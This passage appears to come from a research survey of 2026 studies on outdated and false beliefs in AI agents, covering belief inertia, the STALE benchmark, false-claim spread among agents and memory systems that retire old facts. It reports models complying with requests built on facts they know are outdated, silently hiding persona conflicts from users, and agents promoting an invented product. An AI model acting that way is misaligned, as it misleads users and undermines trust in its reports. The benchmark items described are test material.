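In FrozenLake the wrong belief came from an old record, but an agent can also form one by expecting its own action to have a certain result. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in text-only simulated households. In one example, an agent is told there is a knife on the countertop and then goes off to look for one.

They collected 100 such cases and measured the agents' beliefs with yes-or-no questions. A language model assigns a score ℓ to each possible next word, so they compared its scores for "yes" and "no" to a question q after the history h. To remove any general leaning towards one answer, they subtracted the same difference measured with no history:

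β(h, q) = [ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q)]

Wang and colleagues then reversed the sign where the correct answer was "no", so that a positive value always meant a correct belief. Before the action, the value was close to zero. After the action, but before the agent saw the result, it became strongly negative. Seeing the result raised it only slightly, and it stayed negative. They call this belief inertia.

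Adding a description of the true state to the agent's history corrected the measured beliefs and markedly raised success rates. This suggests that the agents could have done the tasks if their beliefs had reflected what they observed. However, the 100 cases were selected because the agents had ignored an observation, so the size of the improvement doesn't carry over to ordinary runs.

Wang and colleagues tested a method in which the agent writes down what it expects, compares this with what it observes, and then rewrites its beliefs. With the large model DeepSeek V3.2, the success rate rose by 0.7 to 8.0 percentage points, depending on the task and prompting method. Small models trained to use the method gained more, up to 31.6 points.

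Interrupting an agent may affect its performance, apart from any effect of what it learns. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, separated these effects in the same household simulation. They replaced one observation with an older one, then continued the run in two copies from the same state, one in which the agent looked around again and one in which it carried on. Looking again made some failing runs succeed but made others fail that would have succeeded, and control experiments indicated that the new information alone could not explain the benefit. The interruption may therefore also account for part of the improvement after Wang and colleagues' corrections.

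Xiao and colleagues trained a small program to predict when another look would help. In 300 test runs with the model Qwen3-14B, the program raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%, or nine more successful runs. It never interfered with a run in which the observation had been correct.

An agent's own notes can also preserve a false belief for a long time. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a coding assistant called Eko, running on Claude Opus 4.7, control of a body on a simulated island. Thirteen copies each spent thirty hours there without an assigned task. The island and the conversation reset every hour, and only the agent's files carried over.

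Afterwards, Cloos and colleagues asked the agents to build the tallest tower they could in an hour. Two of the experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any agent with no experience. Agent 7, also a weak builder, had written a false rule in its notes that stacking blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. Cloos and colleagues ran the agent for an hour five times with the rule in its notes and five times with every mention of it erased. The agent built significantly taller towers without the rule.

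To see whether any deletion would have this effect, they also erased true notes from other agents. One agent had recorded that throwing a rock hard enough creates extra blocks. Without that note, it built two towers of five blocks on average instead of six, and its scores on three other tasks didn't change. Another agent knew how to throw blocks very high by jumping first. Without that knowledge, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the island's highest point, but it did better at getting many objects up there, probably because it went back to placing them by hand. So a true belief can also lead an agent to use a worse method when the task changes.

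Agent 7's false rule could easily have kept it from placing blocks, and then it would not have found evidence against the rule. Another copy made a similar error, recording that the rock couldn't be placed, but it happened to try again from a greater height and succeeded. Erasing a false rule works if the agent's default assumptions are better, as they were here. If the model had started out with the same mistake, Agent 7 would have needed a correct note to replace the false one.

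### An invented product in later recommendations

When agents publish what they believe, correcting one agent's notes isn't enough. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of six agents that exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a small artificial web. One agent promoted a false claim, for instance that Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan. The other five weren't told to believe the claim, but each one that accepted it published an article supporting it.

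Yu and colleagues tested 540 invented claims on ten models. When asked about a claim directly, without messages or search results, the models accepted at most 9.1% of them. After ten rounds in a group, they accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could talk to whom.

In the first round, one GPT-5.5 agent remained uncertain about the wristband because only one article mentioned it and the others were about different products. In the second round, its search returned three articles about the wristband, and another agent vouched for it. All of this went back to the same fabricated claim, but the agent treated it as confirmation and published its own article.

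For 260 of the claims, Yu and colleagues then asked each of the five agents to recommend three items of the relevant kind, such as products or people. For five of the ten models, the table shows the share of answers that included the invented item.

| Model | Using what it had already read | After another search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.3% | 13.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.6% | 13.1% |
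| GPT-5.5 | 35.5% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.0% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.8% | 72.6% |

The other models fell within the same range. When agents recommended the invented item, they put it first in 65.3 to 92.4% of cases, compared with a third if the order were random. Searching again lowered the rates by at most 5.4 percentage points, because the web the agents searched already contained the false articles.

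Yu and colleagues removed the agent promoting a false claim after four rounds of discussion in groups running on two small models, and acceptance of the claim changed by less than one percentage point over the following rounds. With Qwen3-8B, 84.4% of agents still accepted it at the end. Publishing an article that refuted the claim reduced this to 57.1%, and sending every agent a correction reduced it to 27.8%. A general reminder to think independently, given from the start, only reduced it to 79.7%. These figures measure stated acceptance, so they don't establish how much a correction would reduce false recommendations.

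### Why the rates of harm differ

A false belief does lasting damage only if the agent acts on it, nothing blocks the action and nobody undoes the result in time. As a rough model:

chance of lasting harm = a × (1 − r) × (1 − b) × (1 − u)

Here a is the chance that the agent adopts the belief, r the chance that it corrects the belief before acting, b the chance that something outside the agent blocks the action, and u the chance that someone reverses the damage. Each chance assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. In Copperhollow, a was 1 for trusting agents and 0 for distrusting ones, but b was 1 for this falsehood, so neither kind of agent caused lasting harm. In FrozenLake, nothing blocked or reversed a fatal step, so the harm depended only on a and r.

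The studies also use different models and tasks and count different things, so their headline figures can't be compared directly. GPT-4o died in 74.4% of games with unfiltered memory and 28.0% without any memory, so the memory added 46.4 percentage points. The HotpotQA experiment included only questions that the agents had already answered correctly, so its baseline failure rate is zero.

Another chance to observe helps only if the agent uses it and the new evidence doesn't come from the same error. HotpotQA agents had accurate tools for the rest of the run, and most recovered. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, another call would often have been enough, but the agents had no reason to make one because the result looked plausible. FrozenLake agents already had the correct information and still followed their memory. Yu and colleagues' agents searched again, but the false claim had spread to the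 pages they found.

How much harm an error does depends on whether it can be reversed. In FrozenLake, stepping into a hole ends the game, so the agent can't learn from it. If the agent could climb out and lose one turn, it would lose only a few turns to the same outdated memory, and the fall would correct its belief. Agent 7 on the island could always start another tower, so it lost only height and time to its false rule. A recommendation for an invented product can still be withdrawn before anyone buys the product, but Yu and colleagues' experiment ended with the recommendation.

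Only Copperhollow had an independent check on every action. A similar rule in FrozenLake, refusing any move into a hole, would have prevented every death without changing any memory entries. But an agent that ignored refusals might have spent the whole game trying the same move. A shop could reject recommendations for products missing from its catalogue. That would block recommendations of the Smart Band Rowan, but not a recommendation for a real wristband based on a false belief about what it can do.

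## Tests of whether models notice that a memory has expired

The agents in FrozenLake had a full description of the changed grid. A personal assistant usually has less information, because people rarely point out which of their earlier remarks no longer hold. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem. In its main example, a user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, the user writes that they broke a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that then plans a bike commute would be acting on an outdated belief.

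### Implicit conflicts

Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict, which they define by two conditions:

1. The new remark, combined with general knowledge of the world, rules out a belief that an earlier remark supported.
2. Nothing the user has written since the earlier remark, including the new remark, explicitly withdraws or corrects that belief.

If the user had written "I no longer cycle", the conflict would be explicit, and earlier benchmarks such as LongMemEval already cover explicit contradictions.

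In half of the 400 scenarios, both remarks concern the same attribute of the user. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The other half are propagated conflicts, in which a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another. The broken leg changes the user's health and so undermines the belief about the commute. A truth maintenance system could follow such a link if someone had recorded it, but here the assistant has to infer the link from common sense.

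Some of the new evidence only weakly implies that the old memory has expired. In one example, a user who has got used to the pace of life in Portland later finds that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The assistant is supposed to infer that the user has left Portland, but someone visiting a desert could also find a scorpion. The scoring partly allows for this, because a model asked directly about the old belief only has to recognise that it may no longer hold.

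Language models wrote the remarks and turned each one into a short conversation. Chao and colleagues placed each scenario's two conversations among 48 unrelated ones, making a history of about 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Because a new state, such as having a broken leg, can also end, they dated the final questions to a time when it should still apply. Human reviewers checked every scenario.

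They put three questions to each model about every scenario, in separate calls so that one answer couldn't help with another. For the cyclist, the questions run roughly as follows:

| What the question tests | Question | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the change when asked directly | Does the user still cycle to work? | Probably not, because of the broken leg |
| Resisting a request that presupposes the old fact | The user rides every day, so can you plan their bike maintenance? | Point out that the user can't ride at the moment |
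| Acting on the change unprompted | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | A plan that someone with a broken leg can follow |

Another language model judged the answers. Its verdicts matched those of human judges on 95.8% of a sample of 240 answers. On the unprompted questions, it rejected about one in six answers that the human judges accepted, so those scores are probably somewhat too low.

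### Recognising a change and acting on it

The best model in the original test, Gemini-3.1-pro, gave acceptable answers to 55.2% of the questions. The table compares its results with those of three other models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the project's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*.

| Model | Type of conflict | Asked directly | Old fact presupposed | Acting unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
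| Gemini-3.1-pro | same attribute | 92.0% | 30.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | propagated | 69.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | same attribute | 76.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | propagated | 42.0% | 3.5% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | same attribute | 50.5% | 10.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | propagated | 21.0% | 9.0% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | same attribute | 35.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | propagated | 9.0% | 2.0% | 17.0% |

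When both remarks were about the same attribute, Gemini-3.1-pro recognised the change in 92% of scenarios but resisted the misleading request in only 30%. So in at least 62% of these scenarios, it could tell that the fact had expired but still went along with a request based on the old information. Users often make such requests because they don't expect to repeat what they have already told the assistant.

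A model can also act correctly without recognising that a memory has expired. On propagated conflicts, Claude Opus 4.6 acted correctly in 36.5% of scenarios but recognised the change in only 21.0% when asked directly, so in at least 15.5% it acted correctly without recognising the change. Some of these answers may have been lucky, since a model could recommend a taxi to someone with a broken leg for reasons unrelated to the injury.

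A similar gap appears when no memory is involved. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested models instructed to adopt two incompatible personas. When the models were asked whether the personas were compatible, 33% of responses said they weren't, and another 63% mentioned some tension. During a task, only 7% of responses said the personas were incompatible, 43% mentioned some tension, and the other half gave the user no hint of a problem.

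### New evidence retrieved and ignored

Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory systems, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. Only one did better than GPT-4o-mini reading the history itself, even though a memory store means the assistant no longer has to find two remarks in a very long history. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.7% when it read the history, which they had to shorten to fit the model's context but which still included both relevant conversations. Four of the memory systems scored between 5.1% and 8.3%, and the fifth, LightMem, scored 17.8%.

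Most of LightMem's errors came after it had retrieved the new evidence. For requests that presupposed the old fact, the new evidence was among the 20 retrieved entries in 77.5% of cases, but LightMem still answered wrongly in 99.0% of those. On the unprompted questions, it retrieved the new evidence in 67.8% of cases and failed in 78.6% of those.

LightMem's errors began when it stored the new remark. It compared the remark with the three most similar entries in memory, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. It marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update. It therefore caught about 2% of all outdated entries, and the rest stayed in memory alongside the evidence against them.

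In one scenario, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem correctly answered that the user no longer lived in Seattle. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it ranked the old entry first among the retrieved memories and the best entry about Austin tenth, and its answer began with advice about Seattle. The wording of a request influences which memories the system retrieves, so a request based on an outdated belief tends to retrieve the evidence that once supported that belief.

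Chao and colleagues also measured attention in two Qwen models as the models read the full history. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier part of the text when it processes a later part. The models gave clear weight to both conversations when processing the question, but little weight to the old conversation when processing the new one. This is consistent with a model that chooses between the remarks only once it has a question, rather than reconciling them as it reads. However, attention may not show what causes an answer, and the samples were small.

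### How CUPMem judges old entries

Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMem, settles the conflict when the new remark arrives, before anyone asks a question. It stores beliefs in a fixed set of slots, grouped into ten areas of life such as health, work and transport. The cyclist's commute goes into the slot for the current way of getting to work. When the user mentions the broken leg, CUPMem proceeds as follows:

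1. It extracts the change in the user's state and stores it under health and mobility.
2. It searches for old entries that the change might affect. It looks in the same area, in other areas where a language model expects consequences, and, to a limited extent, in the rest of the memory. A leg injury plausibly affects transport, so the search finds the bike commute.
3. A language model judges each entry it has found. The entry can stay active, become outdated, or give way to a new value. If the old value is no longer safe to use but nothing indicates what has replaced it, CUPMem marks the slot as unknown. This suits the cyclist, who hasn't mentioned how they will now get to work.
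4. When a request comes in, CUPMem works out what it presupposes and checks this against the judgments already made. It bases the answer on active entries and treats outdated ones only as history.

The search in step 2 serves the same purpose as the recorded justifications in a truth maintenance system, but it relies on a model to guess which beliefs depend on each other. The table compares CUPMem with other systems, with results averaged over both types of conflict.

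| System | Asked directly | Old fact presupposed | Acting unprompted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro alone | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |

CUPMem raised a weak model's score above that of the best model in the test, mostly by blocking requests based on outdated facts. It did much less well at acting unprompted, the situation closest to an agent's normal work. The judge's strictness explains only part of this weakness. If the judge wrongly rejected one in six of CUPMem's good answers too, its true score on these tasks would be about 45%, still well below Gemini-3.1-pro's 63.0%.

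One possible reason is that a request for a bike maintenance plan names the belief to check, while a request for a commute plan leaves the system to work out that the leg matters. GPT-4o-mini may also have been poor at turning a correct belief into good advice. This second explanation is supported by a later test in *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which ran CUPMem with a newer Qwen model on 60 propagated conflicts. CUPMem acted correctly in 75.0% of them, compared with 43.0% of those in the original test, although the share of direct questions it answered correctly did not rise.

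In Xiong and colleagues' test, CUPMem used about 2 million tokens per scenario, nine times as many as ordinary retrieval. Chao and colleagues describe it as a prototype aimed at this particular problem, and its fixed slots limit the kinds of belief it can track. They drew up the slots independently of the list of topics used to generate the scenarios, but both cover the everyday circumstances of a single user. A coding agent would need different slots to track its beliefs about branches and servers.

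### Results since the original test

The models in the original test date from March 2026 or earlier, and later results suggest that 55.2% is not a reliable guide to what models can do. Xiong and colleagues reused all 200 propagated conflicts in a different setting, in which an agent hears the old remark and then leaves its team. Its four teammates hear the later conversations, and the agent returns to answer the three questions from retrieved memories. With ordinary retrieval, Gemini-3-flash answered 70.3% correctly, whereas Gemini-3.1-pro, a larger model with a later version number, scored 46.0% on the same conflicts in the original test. The difference was largest for requests that presupposed the old fact, where Gemini-3-flash scored 66.8% and Gemini-3.1-pro scored 14.0%.

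The difference in setting probably accounts for much of the gap, because a smaller model is unlikely to be that much better at the same task. The returning agent read a short list of memories instead of 150,000 tokens, and a different model judged the answers. Gemini-3-flash was also an exception in this setting, where a large Qwen3.5 model answered 28.3% of questions correctly and DeepSeek-v4-flash answered 22.1%. Xiong and colleagues' system, which removes outdated memories before the agent reads them, raised Gemini-3-flash to 88.8%, the Qwen3.5 model to 52.3% and DeepSeek-v4-flash to 54.4%.

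In one of Xiong and colleagues' cases, a user had always been asleep by 10:30 p.m. but later took an evening job at a bookstore and got home after midnight. With ordinary retrieval, the Qwen model recognised the change in schedule and declined to promise a 10:30 bedtime. But when the user asked whether to accept a $100 rent reduction in return for locking a gate at 10:15 every night, the model discussed whether it was safe to go outside at that hour and missed the clash with the job. When their system removed the old bedtime from the retrieved memories, the model advised against signing.

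In the other case, removing the outdated memory wasn't enough. A user had stopped carrying devices and now borrowed whatever tablet was available. The model had access to this fact, but when the user asked about a software licence tied to one machine, it replied that it had too little information to recommend a plan.

Tests on related problems have found similar weaknesses in newer models. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that they identified an average of only 19.79% of the implicit conflicts in users' messages, often mistaking them for ordinary conversation. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) gave five models all the relevant memories, so failed retrieval could not explain their mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most balanced, but all five were better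 at noticing a conflict than at acting sensibly on it.

### Testing models against the AGM postulates

A model that fails STALE may lack common sense about broken legs or may be bad at revising beliefs in general. *AGM-Bench* concentrates on revision by using 2,400 artificial reasoning problems in which logic determines what should change. The problems cover five of the six basic AGM postulates (all except Closure) and a condition called Preservation, under which unrelated beliefs stay as they were. Applied to an agent that learns that its release branch is protected, they would lead to questions like these:

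| Postulate | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Success | Does the agent now believe that the branch is protected? |
| Consistency | Has it stopped believing that the branch is unprotected? |
| Inclusion | Has it added only beliefs that follow from the news and what it already believed? |
| Vacuity | If the news contradicts nothing it believed, has it kept all its old beliefs? |
| Extensionality | Would it have reached the same beliefs if the message had used equivalent wording? |
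| Preservation | Does it still believe what it did about an unrelated server? |

All seven models in the study usually accepted new information and avoided contradictions, but they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. The study also tested Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revision. Over several revisions, the models kept withdrawn information and gave up beliefs that the new information didn't affect. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over a series. Both are from early 2025, so these results may not apply to current models. *DeltaLogic* (2026) found a similar mix of errors in small models when one premise of an argument changed. Some kept their old conclusion, others fell back on uncertain answers, and some revised mostly correctly but occasionally changed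 too much.

Violating a postulate isn't always a fault in an agent, though holding on to withdrawn information clearly is. An agent may be right to reject an implausible message, even though this violates Success. Inclusion also rules out reasonable guesses. For example, an agent that learns that the owners have protected the release branch may suspect that they have protected other branches too. The suspicion doesn't follow logically, but it is a good reason to check the other branches before pushing to them.

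Following Vacuity can produce the mistake that STALE tests for. "The user has broken a leg" doesn't logically contradict "the user cycles to work", so Vacuity requires the agent to keep its belief about the commute unless it also believes that people with broken legs can't cycle. The leg also broke after the user's first remark, so the agent needs to update its beliefs, whereas AGM was designed for revision. As in the example of the book and the magazine, a correct update can give up a belief that the news doesn't contradict, which Vacuity forbids.

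Preservation requires more than the basic AGM postulates do. It is a sensible requirement for most agents, but it needs an exception for beliefs that came from the same faulty search, even if they are about other subjects.

Test questions also often have more than one rational answer. *Belief Revision*, a critique of the AGM approach, points out that many different plausibility rankings can produce the same set of beliefs. A test can therefore fairly mark an answer wrong only if every acceptable ranking rules it out.

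### From wrong answers to harm

STALE mainly tests whether a model notices that a belief is defective, not whether the belief would cause a failure. Its unprompted questions come closer to testing how an agent chooses actions, but the model only gives advice that nobody carries out. If a model still believes that a user with a leg in a cast can cycle, the user will ignore its suggestion to cycle to work, but will lose money if an agent acting on that belief books a non-refundable bike rental.

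The scores also give every mistake the same weight. In STALE, a scenario about advising a user who now lives in a desert to seal windows against damp counts as much as one about an injury. The models can't look something up or wait for the user to confirm it, as a careful agent would before a high-stakes action. Counting wrong answers could therefore overstate the harm from agents that check their beliefs and understate it for agents that act at once.

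The 400 scenarios also do not test for excessive caution, because the old belief has expired in every one. A model that doubted every memory would do well on the direct questions, but as an agent it would keep asking users to confirm things that were still true. *PACMI* (2026) includes a related memory that still holds in each of its 100 test cases, along with questions about the past, for which the old fact is the right answer. Ding and colleagues propose a pilot protocol that scores an agent's answers as well as how it changes its stored records and recovers from errors.

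To measure harm, a test also needs to compare the agent with one that has no memory. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, made this comparison with small Qwen3 models that had to choose one of three actions, such as which room to book for a meeting. In one set of tasks, only the memory indicated the right choice. Without any memory, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, chose correctly 37% of the time, close to chance. When given an outdated note, it followed the note every time and was always wrong, so the note lowered its accuracy by 37 percentage points.

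In another set of tasks, the prompt also contained a current calendar entry with the right room. The 8-billion-parameter model ignored a plain outdated note and chose correctly every time. When Hu and Ramachandran made the note look newer and more plausible, the model followed it every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. The model relied on the note completely in both sets of tasks, but the damage was almost three times as great in this one, where it would otherwise have chosen correctly.

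In a separate analysis, dating the note just one day later than the calendar entry made larger models much more likely to follow the note. An agent could create such a note by accident if it writes down an old fact and records only the date of writing.

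## Experiments on memory systems that retire old facts

Several memory systems delete an old note, rewrite it or mark it as replaced as soon as its replacement arrives. Later searches then return only the current fact, so the agent can't follow the outdated one. Researchers have tested these systems mostly on changes that somebody states outright, such as a new port number or an athlete's new team. Such changes are easier to handle than the implicit conflicts in STALE, but the system still has to recognise that two statements concern the same fact.

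### Why similarity search returns both versions

Most memory stores find entries by similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers that work like coordinates, so texts with similar content end up close together. The system converts a question the same way and passes the closest entries to the language model. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Suppose a memory system stores "the service runs on port 8000" and, after a migration, adds "the service runs on port 8080". The question "Which port does the service run on?" matches both entries about equally well because it mentions the service but neither number. The system returns both entries, and their wording doesn't show which is current.

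A designer might hope to catch the contradiction when the second statement arrives, by measuring how similar it is to the first. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* reports a test of this idea on 98 labelled pairs of statements, where a similarity of 1 is the maximum:

| How the new statement relates to the stored one | Pairs | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Adds detail | 22 | 0.938 |
| Contradicts it | 22 | 0.812 |
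| Repeats it | 32 | 0.800 |
| Concerns something else | 22 | 0.477 |

Contradictions are as similar to the original entry as duplicates are, because changing 8000 to 8080 alters one word, while rephrasing a sentence can alter most of its words. Embedding similarity can help find stored entries on the same subject, but it can't distinguish a repetition from a contradiction. Even at a threshold of 0.98, a third of the pairs that the test classified as duplicates were something else. The sample is small and the similarity scores come from one embedding model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

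### MemStrata's rule

MemStrata, the memory system proposed in the same paper, compares the structure of statements instead. When a statement arrives, it proceeds as follows:

1. If the text is identical to a stored entry, MemStrata drops it.
2. Otherwise, a language model tries to split it into a subject, a relation and one value that could change. "The service runs on port 8000" becomes "the port the service runs on", "is" and "8000". The subject must not contain the value, so that the statement about port 8080 produces the same subject and relation.
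3. MemStrata looks for a current row with that subject and relation. If there is none, it stores the new fact. If there is one with the same value, it counts the statement as a repetition.
4. If the value is different, MemStrata closes the old row, links it to its successor and opens a new row.

Searches cover only open rows, so a question about the port returns just 8080. The closed row stays in a bitemporal record. A separate process uses similarity and a language model's judgment to handle text that doesn't contain a single changeable value.

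Steps 3 and 4 compare facts by a fixed rule, but the rule works only if the language model in step 2 describes the same fact the same way each time. The rule also relies on the order in which reports arrive, so a late report of the old port would retire the correct one.

The tests used 90 pairs of statements about software, such as an old and a new timeout setting. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, answered a question about the current value. The table shows how often it gave the outdated value.

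| What changed | Plain retrieval, model may decline | Plain retrieval, model must answer | MemStrata, model must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function names and similar details | 10% | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration values | 5% | 35% | 0% |
| Version numbers | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Programming interfaces | 30% | 35% | 0% |

With plain retrieval, the model gave few outdated answers about settings and versions when it was allowed to decline, mainly because it often refused to choose. It gave the right value in only 20 to 43% of cases, compared with 95 to 100% with MemStrata. Under pressure to answer, it made fewer errors on version numbers because it could guess that the higher number was newer.

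Another version of MemStrata kept every statement and closed no rows. Average accuracy fell from 99% to 33%, about the same as plain retrieval, so the improvement came from retiring old values. The model also invented details more often when it saw both the old and new values.

These results depend heavily on the wording of the data. The two statements in each pair were identical except for the value, which made it easy to extract matching subjects. In one test set, the rule retired the old value about 97% of the time. When facts were embedded in ordinary prose, extraction worked in only about 44% of cases. MemStrata's accuracy was then 62%, below the 74% for retrieval in which a language model reordered the results. The paper reports the prose test in an appendix and excludes it from the main results.

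A follow-up, *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (Yadav, 2026), used changes from real GitHub projects. Yadav extracted 130 cases from 707 reported issues and their fixes, each a case in which the fix changed one identifiable value. When the model had to answer, it gave the outdated value in 36% of cases with plain retrieval and at most 1.5% with MemStrata. Having a language model reorder the search results didn't help, because that model had no information about which value was newer.

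The test uses real values, but Yadav rewrote each change as two matching statements and kept only cases in which MemStrata's own extractor gave both the same subject and relation. The test therefore measures what happens after the system has recognised that the two statements concern the same fact. It does not show how MemStrata would handle the other 82% of issues. Both papers come from the company that develops MemStrata.

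Even when the sentences matched, MemStrata could miss an update because it ignored capitalization and punctuation when comparing values. For example, it treated a change from "/API" to "/api" as a repetition and kept the old value. Yadav fixed this during the study.

### Recognising that two statements concern the same fact

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how much depends on this recognition. The benchmark uses 892 facts from the public database Wikidata, such as athletes' teams, politicians' offices and companies' owners, that changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. Murshed used 424 to tune the systems and reported results for the other 468. The systems received statements of each fact in chronological order and then had to find its current value.

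Plain similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Murshed then tested systems that overwrite an earlier statement when they classify a new one as being about the same fact. In one condition, every statement used the subject's full name, such as "Marcelo Ebrard". In the other, the first statement used the full name, but later ones could use a short form such as "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard". The table shows how often the current value came first.

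| How the system recognises the same fact | Full names | Short names later |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exact match with a list of names | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Approximate match with a list of names | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Match with a list that includes the short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Judgment of a language model, GLM-4.6 | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Perfect recognition, for comparison | 97.9% | 82.7% |

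Exact matching worked almost perfectly when everyone used the full name. With short names, it stored the versions of a single fact under several entries for 89.3% of facts, so the old versions stayed in memory. The same would happen if one message called a program "the payments service" and the next called it "the billing backend".

When a statement's fact was already in memory, the four candidates given to the language model included the matching entry 97% of the time with full names and 86% with short ones. Even so, the model often failed to merge versions of the same fact, though it rarely merged different facts. The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, because it had no list of names and Murshed tried only one prompt.

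Even with perfect recognition, accuracy fell when statements used short names. The system kept the right statement but couldn't always find it, because the question used the full name and the stored statement didn't. Murshed therefore applied the same name matching to the question as well, which raised accuracy from 71.4% to 83.1% for approximate matching and from 77.6% to 91.2% for the list with short forms.

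A real agent would probably do worse than this. The lists contained exactly the people and organisations that the questions were about, and expanding the list to 2,995 names made approximate matching considerably less accurate. Approximate matching also can't connect a nickname such as "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi. The benchmark has no pronouns, so it doesn't test whether a system can tell who "she" is in "she has moved to Berlin".

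### Putting the newest fact first

If entries have dates, a system can keep every entry and rank the newest first. In Murshed's tests with full names, reordering the two most similar entries by date raised the share of questions for which the current value ranked first from 46.4% to 92.5%. The share was only 53.3% for the 45 facts with three or more versions, because the current version was often not among those two entries.

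However, the better ranking didn't reliably improve the answers. Murshed gave two language models the top five entries without their dates. Reordering had changed the sequence of these entries but hadn't removed the outdated ones. Qwen2.5-14B answered 55.8% of questions correctly with plain retrieval but only 32.9% after the reordering, while GLM-4.6 improved from 61.1% to 67.7%.

To find out why this hurt, Murshed gave the models one or two statements in a fixed order:

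| What the model read before answering | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Current statement only | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Outdated statement, then current | 85.0% | 63.7% |
| Current statement, then outdated | 31.4% | 59.2% |
| Current statement, then outdated, both with years | 92.5% | 93.8% |

Qwen2.5-14B tended to answer with the last value it had read. A list that starts with the newest entry puts the older ones closer to the question, which is the worst order for this model. When Murshed reversed the reordered list, putting the newest entry last, the model's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 70.3%. GLM-4.6 was much less sensitive to order, but one outdated statement still lowered its accuracy by at least 35 percentage points.

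Murshed also compared a system that had overwritten old versions with one that had kept them. Both returned the same top result for every question, but Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% correctly with the first system and 32.7% with the second. A test that checks only whether the top result is current would give both systems the same score.

Showing the year beside each entry removed almost all of this difference. Both models then answered about 96% of questions correctly, even with plain retrieval. This weakens the claim in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* that plain retrieval can't avoid outdated answers, since the entries in that paper's tests had no dates. Adding dates is an easy remedy when they are reliable, but the small models in Hu and Ramachandran's tests followed an outdated note when its date made it look newer.

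### What four systems do with a replaced fact

Murshed ran three widely available memory systems, and a reimplementation of a fourth, on 150 of the facts. They treat replaced facts differently:

- Mem0 has a language model compare new information with similar memories and decide whether to add, update or delete an entry. This applies to version 0.1.118. In version 2.0.11, the standard way of adding information only adds entries.
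- Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the memory service Zep, stores facts as links between people, places and things. When a new fact contradicts an old one, it marks the old link as invalid and keeps it.
- LangMem, from the software company LangChain, has a model rewrite similar memories and insert new ones. By default it doesn't delete any.
- ERASE searches for stored facts related to the new information and has a model decide whether to keep, rewrite or delete each of them. It then adds the new information.

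In the table, Qwen2.5-14B both managed the memory and answered the questions, without seeing any dates.

| System | Correct answers, full names | Correct answers, short names later |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Mem0 0.1.118 | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Graphiti, standard search | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts ranked first | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem | 83.3% | 60.0% |
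| ERASE, reimplemented | 86.7% | 80.7% |

LangMem and ERASE are effectively tied when statements use full names, because a gap of three or four points on 150 facts is only about five answers.

Graphiti detected most of the changes, marking 157 links as invalid when 179 facts had been replaced. But its standard search returned valid and invalid links together, so it did little better than plain retrieval. Ranking the valid links first raised accuracy by 30 points without any further use of a language model. An agent can therefore act on an expired fact even when its memory correctly marks that fact as expired.

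Mem0's older version often recorded that it had updated a memory but left the old text in place. The current fact came first for 91.3% of questions according to the system's own labels, but for only 57.3% according to the memories' actual text.

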